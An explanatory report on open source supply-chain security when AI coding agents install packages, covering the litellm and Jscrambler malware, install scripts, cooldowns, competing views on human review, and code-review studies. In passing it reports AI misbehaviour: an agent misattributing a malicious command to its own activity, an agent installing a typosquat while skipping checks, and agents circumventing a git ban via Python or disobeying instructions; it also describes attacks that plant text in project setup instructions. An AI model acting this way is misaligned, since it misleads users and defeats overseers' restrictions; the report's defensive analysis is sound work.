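# Human code review and open source security when AI agents install the software

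## How open source code reaches a user and who checks it

Open source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and reuse. Most of it reaches users as packages, which are units of code that developers publish for others to reuse. A package that a program needs is called a dependency. That package may need other packages, which are the program's transitive dependencies. Public hosting services called registries store the packages, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and crates.io for Rust. When a developer types one command, a package manager downloads the package and all its dependencies, including the transitive ones.

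Most open source code comes from people its users don't know. Users have relied on someone checking it, whether a maintainer who reviews contributions or a developer who considers whether a package is safe to install. AI coding agents now choose packages and run install commands themselves, often with no person watching. How much this weakens security depends on how much checking people did before, and at which stages.

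### From a proposed change to a running program

litellm is a Python package through which a program can use language models from many providers. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), users install it 15 to 20 million times in a typical week. In March 2026 attackers used it to spread malware, which makes its route worth following.

A change starts with a contributor, who can be anyone. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022) describes who has what access to a project. Contributors can read the project's repository (the archive of its source code and past changes) but cannot alter it. They propose the change, and a maintainer, who can alter the repository, decides whether to merge it. Neither necessarily knows the other's real name. Maintainers come to trust an account because of the good work submitted from it, and some contributors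 become maintainers that way.

Code is easiest to inspect at this stage, because the proposal shows exactly which lines change. In code review, someone other than the author reads those lines, usually before the merge. Projects largely decide for themselves whether to require it. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) cites an industry checklist that called for review by two people, but projects follow it by choice. The researchers also examined the latest ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries. Only 9.0% of the packages had review for all the code changes that the researchers could trace to a repository.

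Next, a build process turns the source code into files for release, and someone uploads them to the registry. The registry keeps its own copy, which may not match the repository. Imtiaz and Williams found that 20.1% of the updates contained at least one file with no counterpart in the repository. Such files can be harmless, since builds often generate code automatically, but someone who reads only the repository will not have read them.

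The litellm attackers exploited this gap. They had obtained a token, a credential that lets its holder publish, and used it to upload version 1.82.8 directly to PyPI at 10:52 UTC on March 24, 2026. FutureSearch, the AI company that first reported the attack, notes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the project's repository had no matching release. A reviewer could therefore have read all the code in the repository without detecting the attack.

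Registries forbid malware, but that does not oblige them to look for it. Under its terms of use, npm "may, but does not promise to, review content". GitHub, which owns npm, says in *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) that since July 2026 npm has scanned each new release before anyone can install it. The scan typically takes about five minutes, after which npm publishes the release, blocks it or holds it for a person to examine. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies on outside researchers to scan packages and report what they find. Some malware gets through. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious Python packages, describes a package that stole cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024, with 37,100 downloads.

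npm also offers maintainers an optional last look. Under the procedure in npm's *Staged publishing*, a release waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of the password. The maintainer can download the files and read them first. But one confirmation can release up to 100 package versions, so an approval proves that a maintainer was present and not that anyone read the code.

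The person who installs the package bears the most responsibility for its safety and has the least means to check it. npm's terms put the use of its packages at the user's "sole risk" and cap the company's liability at $50. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a count by Zimmermann and colleagues that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Ladisa and colleagues conclude that the number of dependencies makes rigorous review impractical for any one consumer, who has to trust the community to find problems in time.

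A user who has checked a package once may receive different code the next time they install it. A lock file prevents silent changes by recording exact versions and checksums of their contents. Without one, each installation may fetch a newer version. PyPI estimates that, at the time of the attack, 40 to 50% of litellm installs were fetching the latest version.

### Installing is already running

Many package managers run code from a package during installation, before any program uses it, often for legitimate reasons such as compiling parts of the package for the user's machine. That code has the permissions of the user who ran the install command, so it can read that user's files, open network connections, and collect passwords and access keys. Inspecting the package after installing it may therefore be too late.

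How a package can run code during installation depends on the language. Ladisa, Sahin and colleagues (2023) compared seven package managers in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Malicious Third-Party Dependencies*. In npm, a package could name scripts to run before, during or after installation. In Python, the package manager runs a file called setup.py when it installs a package from source, but it runs nothing from a prebuilt package, which it prefers where one exists. Ruby, PHP and Rust had their own ways to run code during installation, while the researchers found none for Go or Java.

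Attackers heavily favour this route. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes 219 newly discovered malicious packages on PyPI, of which 94.4% attacked during installation and 4.2% when a program first loaded the package. Honest packages need the feature far less. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) reports that 2.2% of npm packages declare install scripts. In July 2026, simply installing version 8.14.0 of the Jscrambler npm package ran a script that started a hidden program, which collected cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets, browser data and the configuration files of AI coding tools, according to SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026).

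That same month npm changed its default. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced version 12, which does not run install scripts from dependencies unless the project has explicitly allowed them. This blocks a common method of attack for people who have upgraded, but the package is still downloaded, and its ordinary code still runs once a program uses it. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package with millions of recorded downloads that had no install script. The trigger was in the function that stores an item, which is the package's main purpose. The security company Checkmarx, which analysed the package, interprets this as an adaptation to npm's new rule. The dates are consistent with that interpretation, since the first upload came on June 18, nine days after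 GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) gave notice of the change.

The litellm malware instead placed a file in a folder that Python reads whenever it starts, so any Python program on the machine would set it off, even one that didn't use litellm. PyPI describes the malware as running on install, while FutureSearch describes it as running the next time Python starts. On a developer's laptop these may be only a few seconds apart, but the difference determines whether a defence that blocks only install scripts would stop the malware.

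### Vulnerabilities and malicious code

A vulnerability is an unintended flaw that an attacker can exploit. Malicious code is code that somebody wrote or inserted to harm whoever runs it. The two require different checks, though people often call both "insecure packages".

Suppose a project asks for version 2.30.0 of requests, a popular Python package for fetching web pages. Bagmar and Saraf used this version as a test case because it has a published vulnerability. The package name is correct, its developers are honest, and the file is the one they released. A search for hidden malware would find none, and a valid signature would only confirm that the flawed code is authentic. Checking the version against a list of known vulnerabilities would catch the flaw.

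A few minutes after litellm 1.82.8 was uploaded, no list mentioned it. Bagmar and Saraf define a secure installation by three properties: the package comes from a trusted source, its name is the one the developer meant, and its version has no known unpatched vulnerability. The poisoned litellm would have had all three at that point. A guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) shows that this version now has an entry in a database of known malicious packages, but the entry protects only people who install later.

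Some measures reduce the risk from malware but increase the risk from unpatched flaws. One is a waiting period, or cooldown, which blocks the installation of any release until it has been public for a set time, three days in PyPI's example. The wait gives researchers time to find malware, but it also keeps the flawed version in place when the new release is a security fix. Two widely used update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, therefore exempt security updates from the wait by default.

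Finding vulnerabilities and finding malicious code are different tasks for human reviewers too. The author of a vulnerability does not know it is there, so the reviewer has to notice a consequence that the author missed. Malicious code is deliberate, and its author has usually tried to make it look unremarkable, so a reviewer who is good at finding vulnerabilities may still miss it.

### Six things a person can do

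"Human oversight" of packages covers several jobs, and they can fail separately. Six functions are worth keeping apart:

1. Choosing a package: deciding that the software needs it, under this name, from this source, in this version.
2. Inspecting its code before trusting it.
3. Pausing before running it, so that there is a moment in which someone can still stop.
4. Noticing odd behaviour afterwards.
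5. Warning others, such as the registry, the maintainers and other users.
6. Answering for the decision: having to explain it and bear the consequences.

The litellm attack shows how unevenly these functions can operate. In FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, one of the company's engineers describes what happened on his laptop. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, automatically started an MCP server, a helper program that connects a model to outside tools. A launcher fetched that program's dependencies, including the newest version of litellm. According to FutureSearch's timeline, this happened at 10:58, six minutes after the upload. Nobody chose or inspected litellm that morning, and there was no pause. Ordinary automation had removed the first three functions without any AI decision.

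The fourth worked by luck, because a bug made the malware copy itself endlessly and the laptop froze with 11,000 processes running. The engineer asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to investigate. Claude first attributed the suspicious command to its own harmless activity. The engineer did not believe this and kept pressing, and further investigation found the package, which he said he would never have found alone. He then warned PyPI and the maintainers.

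PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and quarantined the package after 2 hours and 32 minutes. The quarantine prevented further downloads, but by then the poisoned versions had been downloaded more than 119,000 times. Better-written malware would have left the laptop running normally, and the engineer would have had nothing to notice.

### When an agent runs the command

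A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and changes software to complete a task. The model only produces text, so a program called a harness carries out its commands and determines which of them need a person's permission. Claude Code, Copilot CLI and Codex CLI are harnesses, and the same model can behave quite differently in different harnesses.

A developer might tell an agent to set up a project. The agent reads the project's instructions, finds an install command and runs it with access to the developer's whole working environment, including cloud credentials and access keys. Bagmar and Saraf describe this as a chain of delegations in which the developer relies on the agent, the agent on the project's files, and the package manager on the registry. Nobody along the chain checks whether the package's name, source or version matches what the developer wanted.

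The first job the agent takes over from the developer is choosing which packages to install, though the developer still chooses the task and perhaps the project. Inspection also passes to the agent, if it happens at all. An agent can open a package and read it, but Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, found that assistants looked at signatures or similar published evidence before installing in only 0.5% of 1,920 trials.

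Whether there is a pause before a command runs depends on the harness. Of the four that Bagmar and Saraf tested, Claude Code showed the command and waited for approval. The other three, started with settings that allow automatic execution, ran commands at once. None of the four automatically checked package names, sources or known vulnerabilities. When a person installs software by hand, the pause was never designed as a safeguard, but in the second or two before pressing enter they might notice a misspelt name or an unfamiliar web address.

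When an agent installs software, users can still notice problems and warn others, but they have less information. Someone who installs a package by hand knows it is new and may connect it with a machine that slows down an hour later. A user who reads only the agent's closing message that setup is complete may not know the package exists. If the agent runs overnight on a remote server, there may be no one to notice anything odd and report it.

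npm's terms hold users solely responsible for any damage to their systems that results from installing a package, and make no exception for commands an agent typed. The developer, or the developer's employer, is still responsible for the installation, even without having decided to install the package or seen the command.

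## Four views of what human checking protects

Writers on software security disagree about whether developers lose any protection when they never see an install command. Some hold that people's checking is a real safeguard. Others point out that people rarely checked, which implies that agents remove little protection. Some expect machines to read far more code than people ever did. Others would rely on fixed rules and isolation instead of any reviewer, human or machine. Many writers hold more than one of these views.

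### People's checking is a real safeguard

The classic argument predates most worries about malicious packages. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) wanted to explain why Linux, an operating system built by thousands of part-time volunteers, was so stable. He wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," and called this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. More precisely, if enough people test a program and work on its code, someone will quickly identify almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. These may be different people, and Torvalds told Raymond that finding the problem is harder than fixing it.

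Raymond argues that debugging is easy to divide among many people. Programmers who build something together have to keep talking to one another, which takes effort that grows roughly with the square of their number. People looking for bugs mostly need to talk only to whoever coordinates the project. Each new user also runs the program in a slightly different way and brings different tools, so a bug that baffles most people may be obvious to one of them.

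Having "enough" users matters a lot. In an invented example where each user independently has a 1% chance of spotting a certain bug, the chance that at least one of 300 users spots it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With two users, it is about 2%.

Raymond defended his law on this ground after Heartbleed, a severe flaw disclosed in 2014 in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. "There weren't any eyeballs," he said in an interview that appears in Business Standard's *Heartbleed highlights a contradiction in the web*. That is a fair defence, but it makes the law hard to apply, since someone choosing a package can rarely tell how many people have looked at it. Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* makes the more modest claim that code anyone can read is likely to get better review than code only ten employees can see, which could be true even if neither gets enough.

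Raymond was writing about accidental bugs, but attackers disguise malicious code. If the disguise cuts each user's chance of finding the code from 1% to 0.01%, there is only a 3% chance that any of 300 users will find it. Still, only one person needs to find it, as Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, did in March 2024. He noticed that the remote login program on his machine was using more processor time than usual. Cox describes in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* how Freund traced this to a compression library, where an attacker had planted a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's systems.

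Bagmar and Saraf argue for the value of checks by the individual installer. They call the missing checks before installation the "install gap", and argue that it has been survivable because of "the brief manual review before a developer hits enter". This review can catch things that a malware scanner would not look for. In the attacks they study, the attacker edits only a project's setup instructions, so the project itself contains no malicious code for a scanner to find.

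One of Bagmar and Saraf's own figures suggests that this protection sometimes fails. The Python package sklearn is a deprecated placeholder that only tells users to install scikit-learn instead. It was downloaded about 1.77 million times in 30 days, which they attribute to developers who meant scikit-learn. Many of these downloads probably came from automated systems repeating a mistake that a person made first. Their experiments tested agents, not people, so they do not show how often the pause prevents a bad installation.

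Governments want to keep a pause of this kind for agents, at least for high-stakes actions. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries, including CISA and the NSA in the United States, tell organisations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without a person's prior approval. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Their examples are system resets, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. They do not name package installation, but elsewhere they list agents that load new packages as a risk, and an installation that runs a stranger's code with access to an organisation's credentials would seem to count as high-impact.

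Companies also rely on human review because they lack a better option. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) summarises a day of discussion among 12 practitioners from nine companies. The participants treated human review as the standard way to catch malicious changes because they knew of no reliable automated method. They also considered it error-prone, and a package with only one or two active maintainers cannot rely on review by several people.

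### People rarely looked

In *Our Software Dependency Problem*, Cox (2019), who helped design how the Go programming language handles dependencies, recommends checking a package by reading its documentation and some of its code and running its tests. He also recommends reviewing its bug reports and change history and searching for known vulnerabilities. Ideally, the developer would do the same for every transitive dependency. Cox writes that most of the time, though, the whole decision is "let's see what happens." He doubts that anyone does all of these checks for every new package, and he has done only part of them for some of his own.

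His explanation is mainly that package managers have made adding a package almost effortless without making it much easier to inspect one. In early 2019, the npm package escape-string-regexp had only eight lines of code, but almost a thousand other packages listed it as a dependency, and about 30% of the 750,000 packages on npm needed it at least indirectly. The npm community learned that many popular projects relied on another tiny package, left-pad, only when its author deleted it in 2016 and other people's builds broke. Developers who did not know they were using a package could not have been checking it.

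According to Cox, developers also have less reason than they once did to trust the people behind the code. Companies used to buy software from known suppliers, whom they could usually sue. The large open source packages that came next had well-known reputations. Many of today's small packages have neither a supplier to sue nor a well-known reputation, but developers install them anyway. In 2018 an attacker used event-stream, a popular npm package, to steal Bitcoin from the users of a wallet app. The malicious code was in a second package, which a new release of event-stream had added as a dependency. Nobody discovered it for two and a half months.

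The 2025 argument for waiting before installing new releases also relies little on the installer's own checking. In November of that year, the security engineer William Woodruff urged developers to adopt such waiting periods. Willison (2025) agrees in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, explaining that other people usually spot a compromised release quickly, often within hours. Users who apply upgrades automatically on the day of release are most at risk. If this is right, users get much of the benefit of other people's checking just by waiting. An agent can wait as well as a person can, so letting it run the install command might seem to reduce security very little.

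Cox does not draw that conclusion. He wants people to inspect more, and he writes that upgrades "should not be completely automatic". The conclusion also does not follow from his premise alone, because somebody still has to find the malware. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait to install new versions rely on others to install them first and get hacked.

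Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Package managers need to cool down* that the delay also gives security companies time to act. This partly answers Paterson, because a company that scans new releases does not need a victim to alert it. But the FutureSearch engineer whose laptop froze helped protect everyone who would have installed litellm later, even though he had not inspected it. If agents on unattended servers replace people like him, users lose this protection even if Cox is right that hardly anyone inspected packages beforehand.

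### Machines can read more than people ever did

If the problem with inspection is that it takes too much work, AI agents might solve it. Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, argue that many sound ideas in security have failed because they needed more labour or expertise than anyone could supply. They say AI agents have "cognitive stamina", meaning that an agent examines the last file as carefully as the first. Once someone has built and validated an agent for a task, running many copies costs little.

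For open source packages, they suggest that agents could read whole repositories, list every dependency with its version and check the list against databases of known vulnerabilities. They could also flag package names that look like imitations. The most ambitious suggestion is that agents could watch new contributors, studying what is publicly known about them and examining each change they submit for suspicious behaviour. Maintainers would then have to take less on trust. Agents could in effect serve as the reviewers, or "eyeballs", that Raymond found missing in the case of Heartbleed.

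Ciocarlie and colleagues present this as a proposal about what agents "may" or "could" do. Bagmar and Saraf have some evidence that agents have this ability but often don't use it. In one of their runs, an agent installed tdqm, a misspelt imitation of the popular package tqdm. When the researchers later asked whether it had verified the package, the agent described in full the checks it had skipped.

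However, many copies of one agent are not equivalent to many people. Raymond's argument depends on users who differ from one another, and the 95% in the example above assumes that each user's chance is independent of the others'. If every copy of a model misses the same trick, 300 copies are no better than one. An attacker may also be able to test malicious code on the same model and rework it until it passes. Using several models would help to the extent that they make different mistakes.

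Ciocarlie and colleagues add the condition that agents doing security work must themselves be secure. Their critics disagree with them mainly about whether anyone can meet it.

### No reviewer should be relied on

Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) are enthusiastic users of coding agents and do not want to supervise every step. In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, they propose treating the agent as untrusted, along with any instructions it picks up from what it reads and any code it writes. They reach this position by rejecting the alternatives one at a time.

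Requiring the user to approve each command works as long as the user pays attention, but it removes most of the benefit of having an agent, and most developers would eventually choose "allow all". A list of permitted or forbidden commands fails because agents find ways around it. Some agents that could not use the version-control program git reportedly reached the same functions through a Python script. Instructions to the model are also unreliable, since agents sometimes disobey them, apologise and then disobey again. A second AI that monitors the first can help, but an attacker who can trick the first may also be able to trick the second.

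The remaining approach is isolation. Vyskočil and colleagues run the agent in a container, a closed-off environment on the developer's machine, and keep personal files and credentials outside it. This approach doesn't depend on anyone recognising the malware. Cox makes a similar point about event-stream, a package for processing streams of data. Its malicious code used parts of the system unrelated to that job, so limiting what the package could reach might have stopped the theft even though no one had read the code.

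The number of packages involved also favours this view. In *Can We Retain the Benefits of Transitive Dependencies Without Undermining Security?*, Tratt describes a program with 20 direct dependencies and 161 indirect ones, all of which he has to trust equally. People trust a friend's friend somewhat less than a friend, and their trust falls further with each step. Trust in dependencies can't fall in the same way, because a flaw in even the most distant package is a flaw in the program.

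One participant in the summit that Rahman and colleagues describe gave a theoretical reason for pessimism about reviewers. They compared detecting malicious code to the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop, which has been proven impossible for any algorithm to solve for every program. The comparison suggests that no method can classify every program correctly, but it doesn't rule out a method that catches nearly all the malware that attackers actually write.

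This view also relies on fixed rules. Bagmar and Saraf propose a pre-install check, an ordinary program that verifies a package's name, source and version before any of its code runs. They found that it closed most of the gap they had measured. Persuasive text in a project's instructions has no effect on such a program. But Vyskočil and colleagues' point about lists of commands could apply here too, since an agent might download code by a route the check does not cover. A rule is therefore safest when something outside the agent's control enforces it.

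Isolation also has limits. In 2019 Cox called it "still too difficult and rarely done", and participants in the 2024 summit said it works poorly for languages in which a program can generate and run new code as it goes. A container may keep a malicious package away from the developer's files, but if the package ends up in the finished product, the product's users will run it without the container. Vyskočil and colleagues themselves want people to keep reviewing the code that agents write.

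### Which views are compatible

Raymond and Cox can both be right, because Linus's Law is about what a crowd discovers after release, while Cox describes what individuals check before they install. Raymond's users find bugs largely by running the software, and he praises Torvalds for releasing new versions early and often, at times more than once a day. People who use these new versions are running code that few others have examined. If both are right, the earliest users bear the risk and everyone else benefits, which is close to Paterson's complaint.

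Cox also disagrees with Bagmar and Saraf less than it seems. A developer who never reads a package's code might still notice that its name is misspelt. The two views conflict only if "let's see what happens" means that people did not even look at the name.

Waiting periods combine several of the views because they are fixed rules meant to give human and machine reviewers time to work. Nesbitt surveyed them at the request of Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python language. Larson wants every package manager to support a waiting period so that responses to automated attacks come "back into the realm of human intervention". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also combine approaches. They recommend human approval, lists of approved tools, isolation, and a second agent that checks new tasks against an organisation's policy.

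Machine reviewers and isolation can also work together, since a scanner that misses some malware doesn't weaken a container. They conflict when someone drops another protection because a machine reviewer found nothing wrong, for example by letting an agent install whatever a second agent has approved. Ciocarlie and colleagues expect that agents can take over much of the work of deciding which contributors and packages to trust, but Vyskočil and colleagues would not let the safety of a developer's machine depend on those decisions.

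### Where the views part

The remaining disagreements are largely about facts, and five questions cover most of them.

1. Does human review find vulnerabilities? Raymond's argument requires that people find a good share of them, and that additional people keep finding ones the first few missed.
2. Does review stop code that somebody planted on purpose? Success with honest mistakes would not settle this.
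3. What did people check before they installed a package? If they did not look even at the name and the source, the pause before pressing enter protected very few of them.
4. How do agents compare? The fair comparison is with what developers really did, and not with the careful developer who follows Cox's advice.
5. Can people trust machine checks? The answer may differ between fixed rules and models that read code. It also depends on false alarms, since developers tend to switch off a check that keeps blocking harmless packages.

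## Whether code reviewers find vulnerabilities

Researchers have used two methods to test whether human reviewers find vulnerabilities. In experiments, they put known flaws into code and count how many reviewers find them. This gives an exact detection rate, but the reviewers are reading unfamiliar code and have little at stake. Field studies use the records of real projects, where reviewers know the code and care about it, but nobody knows how many flaws the code contained.

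### Detection rates in experiments

Edmundson and colleagues (2013) had 30 hired developers review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. According to Thompson's summary in *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (2017), no reviewer found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not reliably better. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones (correlation 0.39). Some may therefore have scored well partly because they were quicker to call something a vulnerability, and a project that relied on them would spend time dismissing false alarms.

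Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, compared two flaws, both caused by failing to check what a user types in. Their 146 participants, mostly working developers, reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. In one version, the program pasted the user's text straight into a database command, so an attacker could type something that changed what the command did. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a standard textbook example. In the other, employees could buy extra days off, and nothing stopped them from entering a negative number, which would make the company pay them.

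Of the 80 people who were given code with the SQL injection, 52 found it. Only 14 of the 66 who were given code with the negative-number flaw found it, although that flaw takes no more security expertise to understand. People who found the SQL injection mostly said that it was common or that they had seen it before, whereas reviewers had to think of the negative-number attack on their own.

The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let them look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 found the negative-number flaw, but 60 of the 146 participants never found the vulnerability in their code. Carelessness does not seem to explain the misses. The researchers had also planted an ordinary bug to check whether people were taking the task seriously, and participants who found it were not significantly more likely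 to find the vulnerability. Eight of those who missed the negative-number flaw said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

### Telling reviewers to look for security problems

Reviewers in real projects never get a warning that a particular change is vulnerable, but a project could ask them to look for security problems. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of such a request. Its 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java code that registered new users for a website. The code had two flaws. When a database error occurred, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm with well-known weaknesses.

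The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. They told all but the first group to focus on security, and gave two of those three groups a checklist as well.

| Group | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| Instruction and a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
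| Instruction and a 7-item checklist fitted to this code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

With the instruction, the share of people who detected the weak algorithm roughly tripled, and the share who detected the logged password rose from one in 33 to nearly half. The paper calls this an eightfold increase in the probability of detection, but it was the odds that increased eightfold (the number of people who found a flaw divided by the number who did not).

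This greatly affects how many eyeballs are "enough". If reviewers notice flaws independently and each has a 46% chance of finding the logged password, there is a 95% chance that at least one of five reviewers finds it. At 3% each, it takes nearly 100 reviewers to reach the same chance. The 3% is a rough estimate because it is based on one person. Real reviewers are also not fully independent.

Reviewers without the instruction often said they had been looking at something else. One had concentrated on structure and readability, and added that they would probably have missed the logged password anyway. The only person in that group who found it worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this kind of logging.

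The checklists did not significantly improve results, even though both included items that pointed to the two flaws. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. Another plausible explanation is that a checklist can remind reviewers to examine the algorithm, but they still need to know which algorithms are weak. One participant with a checklist judged MD5 to be a good choice.

Ordinary reviewers probably resemble the group without the instruction more than they realise. For *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 practitioners what kinds of problems they look for when reviewing code. Only nine mentioned security, but when asked about it directly, 111 said they always consider it. Both answers may be sincere, since people can believe security matters without thinking of it while they read. Most respondents (126) worked for companies or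 projects that expected them to ensure security, but two-thirds said their companies provided no security training.

The exact percentages from these experiments would not carry over to a real project. A maintainer knows the code, has to deal with the consequences of a mistake, and can ask the author questions. In the 2022 experiment, only 150 of the 522 people who opened it produced usable results, and those who persisted may have been unusually conscientious. Real changes are also often longer than 160 lines, and few contain two vulnerabilities. The comparison between the groups is more reliable than the percentages because participants received their instructions at random.

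### What reviewers catch and miss in real projects

Reviewers find vulnerabilities in their everyday work. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (Bosu and colleagues, 2014) examined 267,046 review requests in ten open source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes that reviewers had caught, or about one in every 650 requests. In Chromium, the open source browser underlying Google Chrome, only about 1% of review comments concerned possible security flaws, according to *A Security Perspective on Code Review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016). Figures this low could mean that reviewers overlook most vulnerabilities, or that most changes contain none.

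Bosu and colleagues also found that changes from less experienced contributors were 1.8 to 24 times more likely to be vulnerable. This supports the common practice of checking newcomers' work more closely. But that practice could also explain part of the difference, because the researchers could count only the flaws that reviewers had noticed, and reviewers notice more flaws when they check more closely.

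*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) examines reviews that caught vulnerabilities and reviews that missed them in Chromium OS, an operating system whose developers must have every change reviewed. The researchers searched the comments from 404,878 reviews for 105 security-related words, then read the promising ones by hand. They kept 516 reviews in which a reviewer had pointed out a real vulnerability and the code's author had accepted the criticism. To find missed vulnerabilities, they started with 239 security bugs that developers had later fixed and traced the repaired lines back to the changes that had introduced the problem. This gave them 374 changes that reviewers had approved despite a vulnerability.

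These numbers can't show what share of vulnerabilities reviewers catch, because the researchers collected the two groups by different methods. They found the successes with a keyword search, which misses comments that use other words, so reviewers may have caught more than 516. They took the failures from a bug tracker, which lists only the flaws that somebody eventually discovered, so reviewers may have missed many more than 374. Dividing 516 by the total of 890 gives 58%, but if reviewers had also approved another 374 vulnerable changes that nobody has discovered yet, the same calculation would give 41%. Medical researchers use this design, called a case-control study, to find out what distinguishes sick people from healthy ones, not to estimate how common a disease is.

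The comparison does show which vulnerabilities are hard to see. Reviewers were more likely to catch a flaw recognisable from a few lines, such as a call to an unsafe function or a wrongly calculated size for a buffer (a block of memory set aside for data). They were more likely to miss flaws that depended on a larger part of the program, such as how it manages logins or how long it keeps using a piece of memory. They also tended to miss poor checking of user input, because a reviewer may have to run the code to see the problem. This fits the experiment with the negative number of holidays, where the missing check was harmful only because of what the program did with the result.

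Reviewers also missed more vulnerabilities when a change touched many directories or when developers had already altered the file many times. They missed fewer when the author and reviewer had often reviewed each other's work or when the change was a bug fix. Longer reviews caught more vulnerabilities, but this does not show that making reviewers take longer would help. Finding a vulnerability prolongs a review because the author has to fix the code and resubmit it.

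In Chromium OS, reviewers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss vulnerabilities, whereas in the 2021 experiment, people who reviewed code more often were better at finding the flaw. A likely explanation is that everyone in the experiment had the same task, while a real project gives its most experienced reviewers the hardest changes. Those reviewers may also have more reviews waiting and less time for each.

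In *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews* (2023), Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues studied reviews of OpenSSL, the encryption library in which the Heartbleed flaw appeared, and the programming language PHP. Previous researchers had mostly searched for comments about recognised vulnerabilities, but they also counted comments about coding weaknesses, which are mistakes that could lead to a vulnerability, such as a miscalculated number. In a preliminary sample of 400 comments from each project, reviewers raised weaknesses 21 to 33.5 times as often as explicit vulnerabilities. Earlier studies may therefore have understated what review contributes, since a reviewer who corrects a calculation may prevent an attack without mentioning security.

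The researchers selected and classified 6,146 of 135,560 comments by hand. Reviewers had raised 35 of the 40 categories of weakness in a standard list, but the subjects they discussed did not match the projects' past vulnerabilities. Errors in handling memory and other resources accounted for 17% to 29% of known vulnerabilities but only 4% to 9% of the comments about weaknesses.

This suggests that reviewers miss many memory errors, but memory errors are often easy to exploit, so they would be prominent among published vulnerabilities even if reviewers caught every kind of mistake equally well. Paul and colleagues' results also suggest that some memory errors are harder to spot than others. A wrong buffer size may be visible in a single line, but a reviewer may need to follow the code through several files to see that a program uses memory after releasing it.

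### Whether more reviewers help

Meneely and colleagues (2014) tested Raymond's law on Chromium, using 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Vulnerable files had more reviews and more reviewers than other files, even after the researchers accounted for file size. Raymond's law implies the opposite, that files with more reviewers should have fewer vulnerabilities.

That does not mean that adding a reviewer makes code worse, because files that attract many reviewers tend to be riskier to begin with. Code that processes data from unknown websites is hard to get right, changes often, and interests attackers, so a sensible project would assign more reviewers to it. Adjusting for file size removes only a small part of this difference. Thompson also mentions a possible "bystander" effect, in which each reviewer assumes that somebody else has checked the difficult part.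 The two explanations are hard to distinguish from project records, and both could be true.

Meneely and colleagues also found that files were less likely to be vulnerable when their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews of security fixes. This finding is harder to dismiss, because if Chromium sends its security specialists to the riskiest files, that should make specialists look less effective than they are. The number of reviewers may therefore matter less than whether one of them has dealt with vulnerabilities before.

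Thompson compared whole projects instead of files. His sample contained 2,881 GitHub projects with 354,548 pull requests (proposals to merge a change). He counted a pull request as unreviewed if its author merged it and nobody had commented. Since he could not read all 464,280 bug reports and other issues, he trained a model to estimate what share of each project's issues were security bugs. On test data, its estimates were off by four percentage points on average.

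Projects with more unreviewed pull requests had more security bugs, after controlling for factors such as project size, age and popularity. The relationship was weak: ten additional unreviewed pull requests were associated with 1.7% more security bugs, and three-quarters of the projects had ten or fewer in total. The number of people who commented on a typical pull request had no significant relationship with security bugs, so Thompson did not reproduce the Chromium result. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because a project-wide average doesn't show whether reviewers concentrated on the risky files.

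He also counted a change as reviewed if a second person merged it without reading it. This would tend to hide some of the benefit of careful review, because the "reviewed" group included changes that nobody had inspected.

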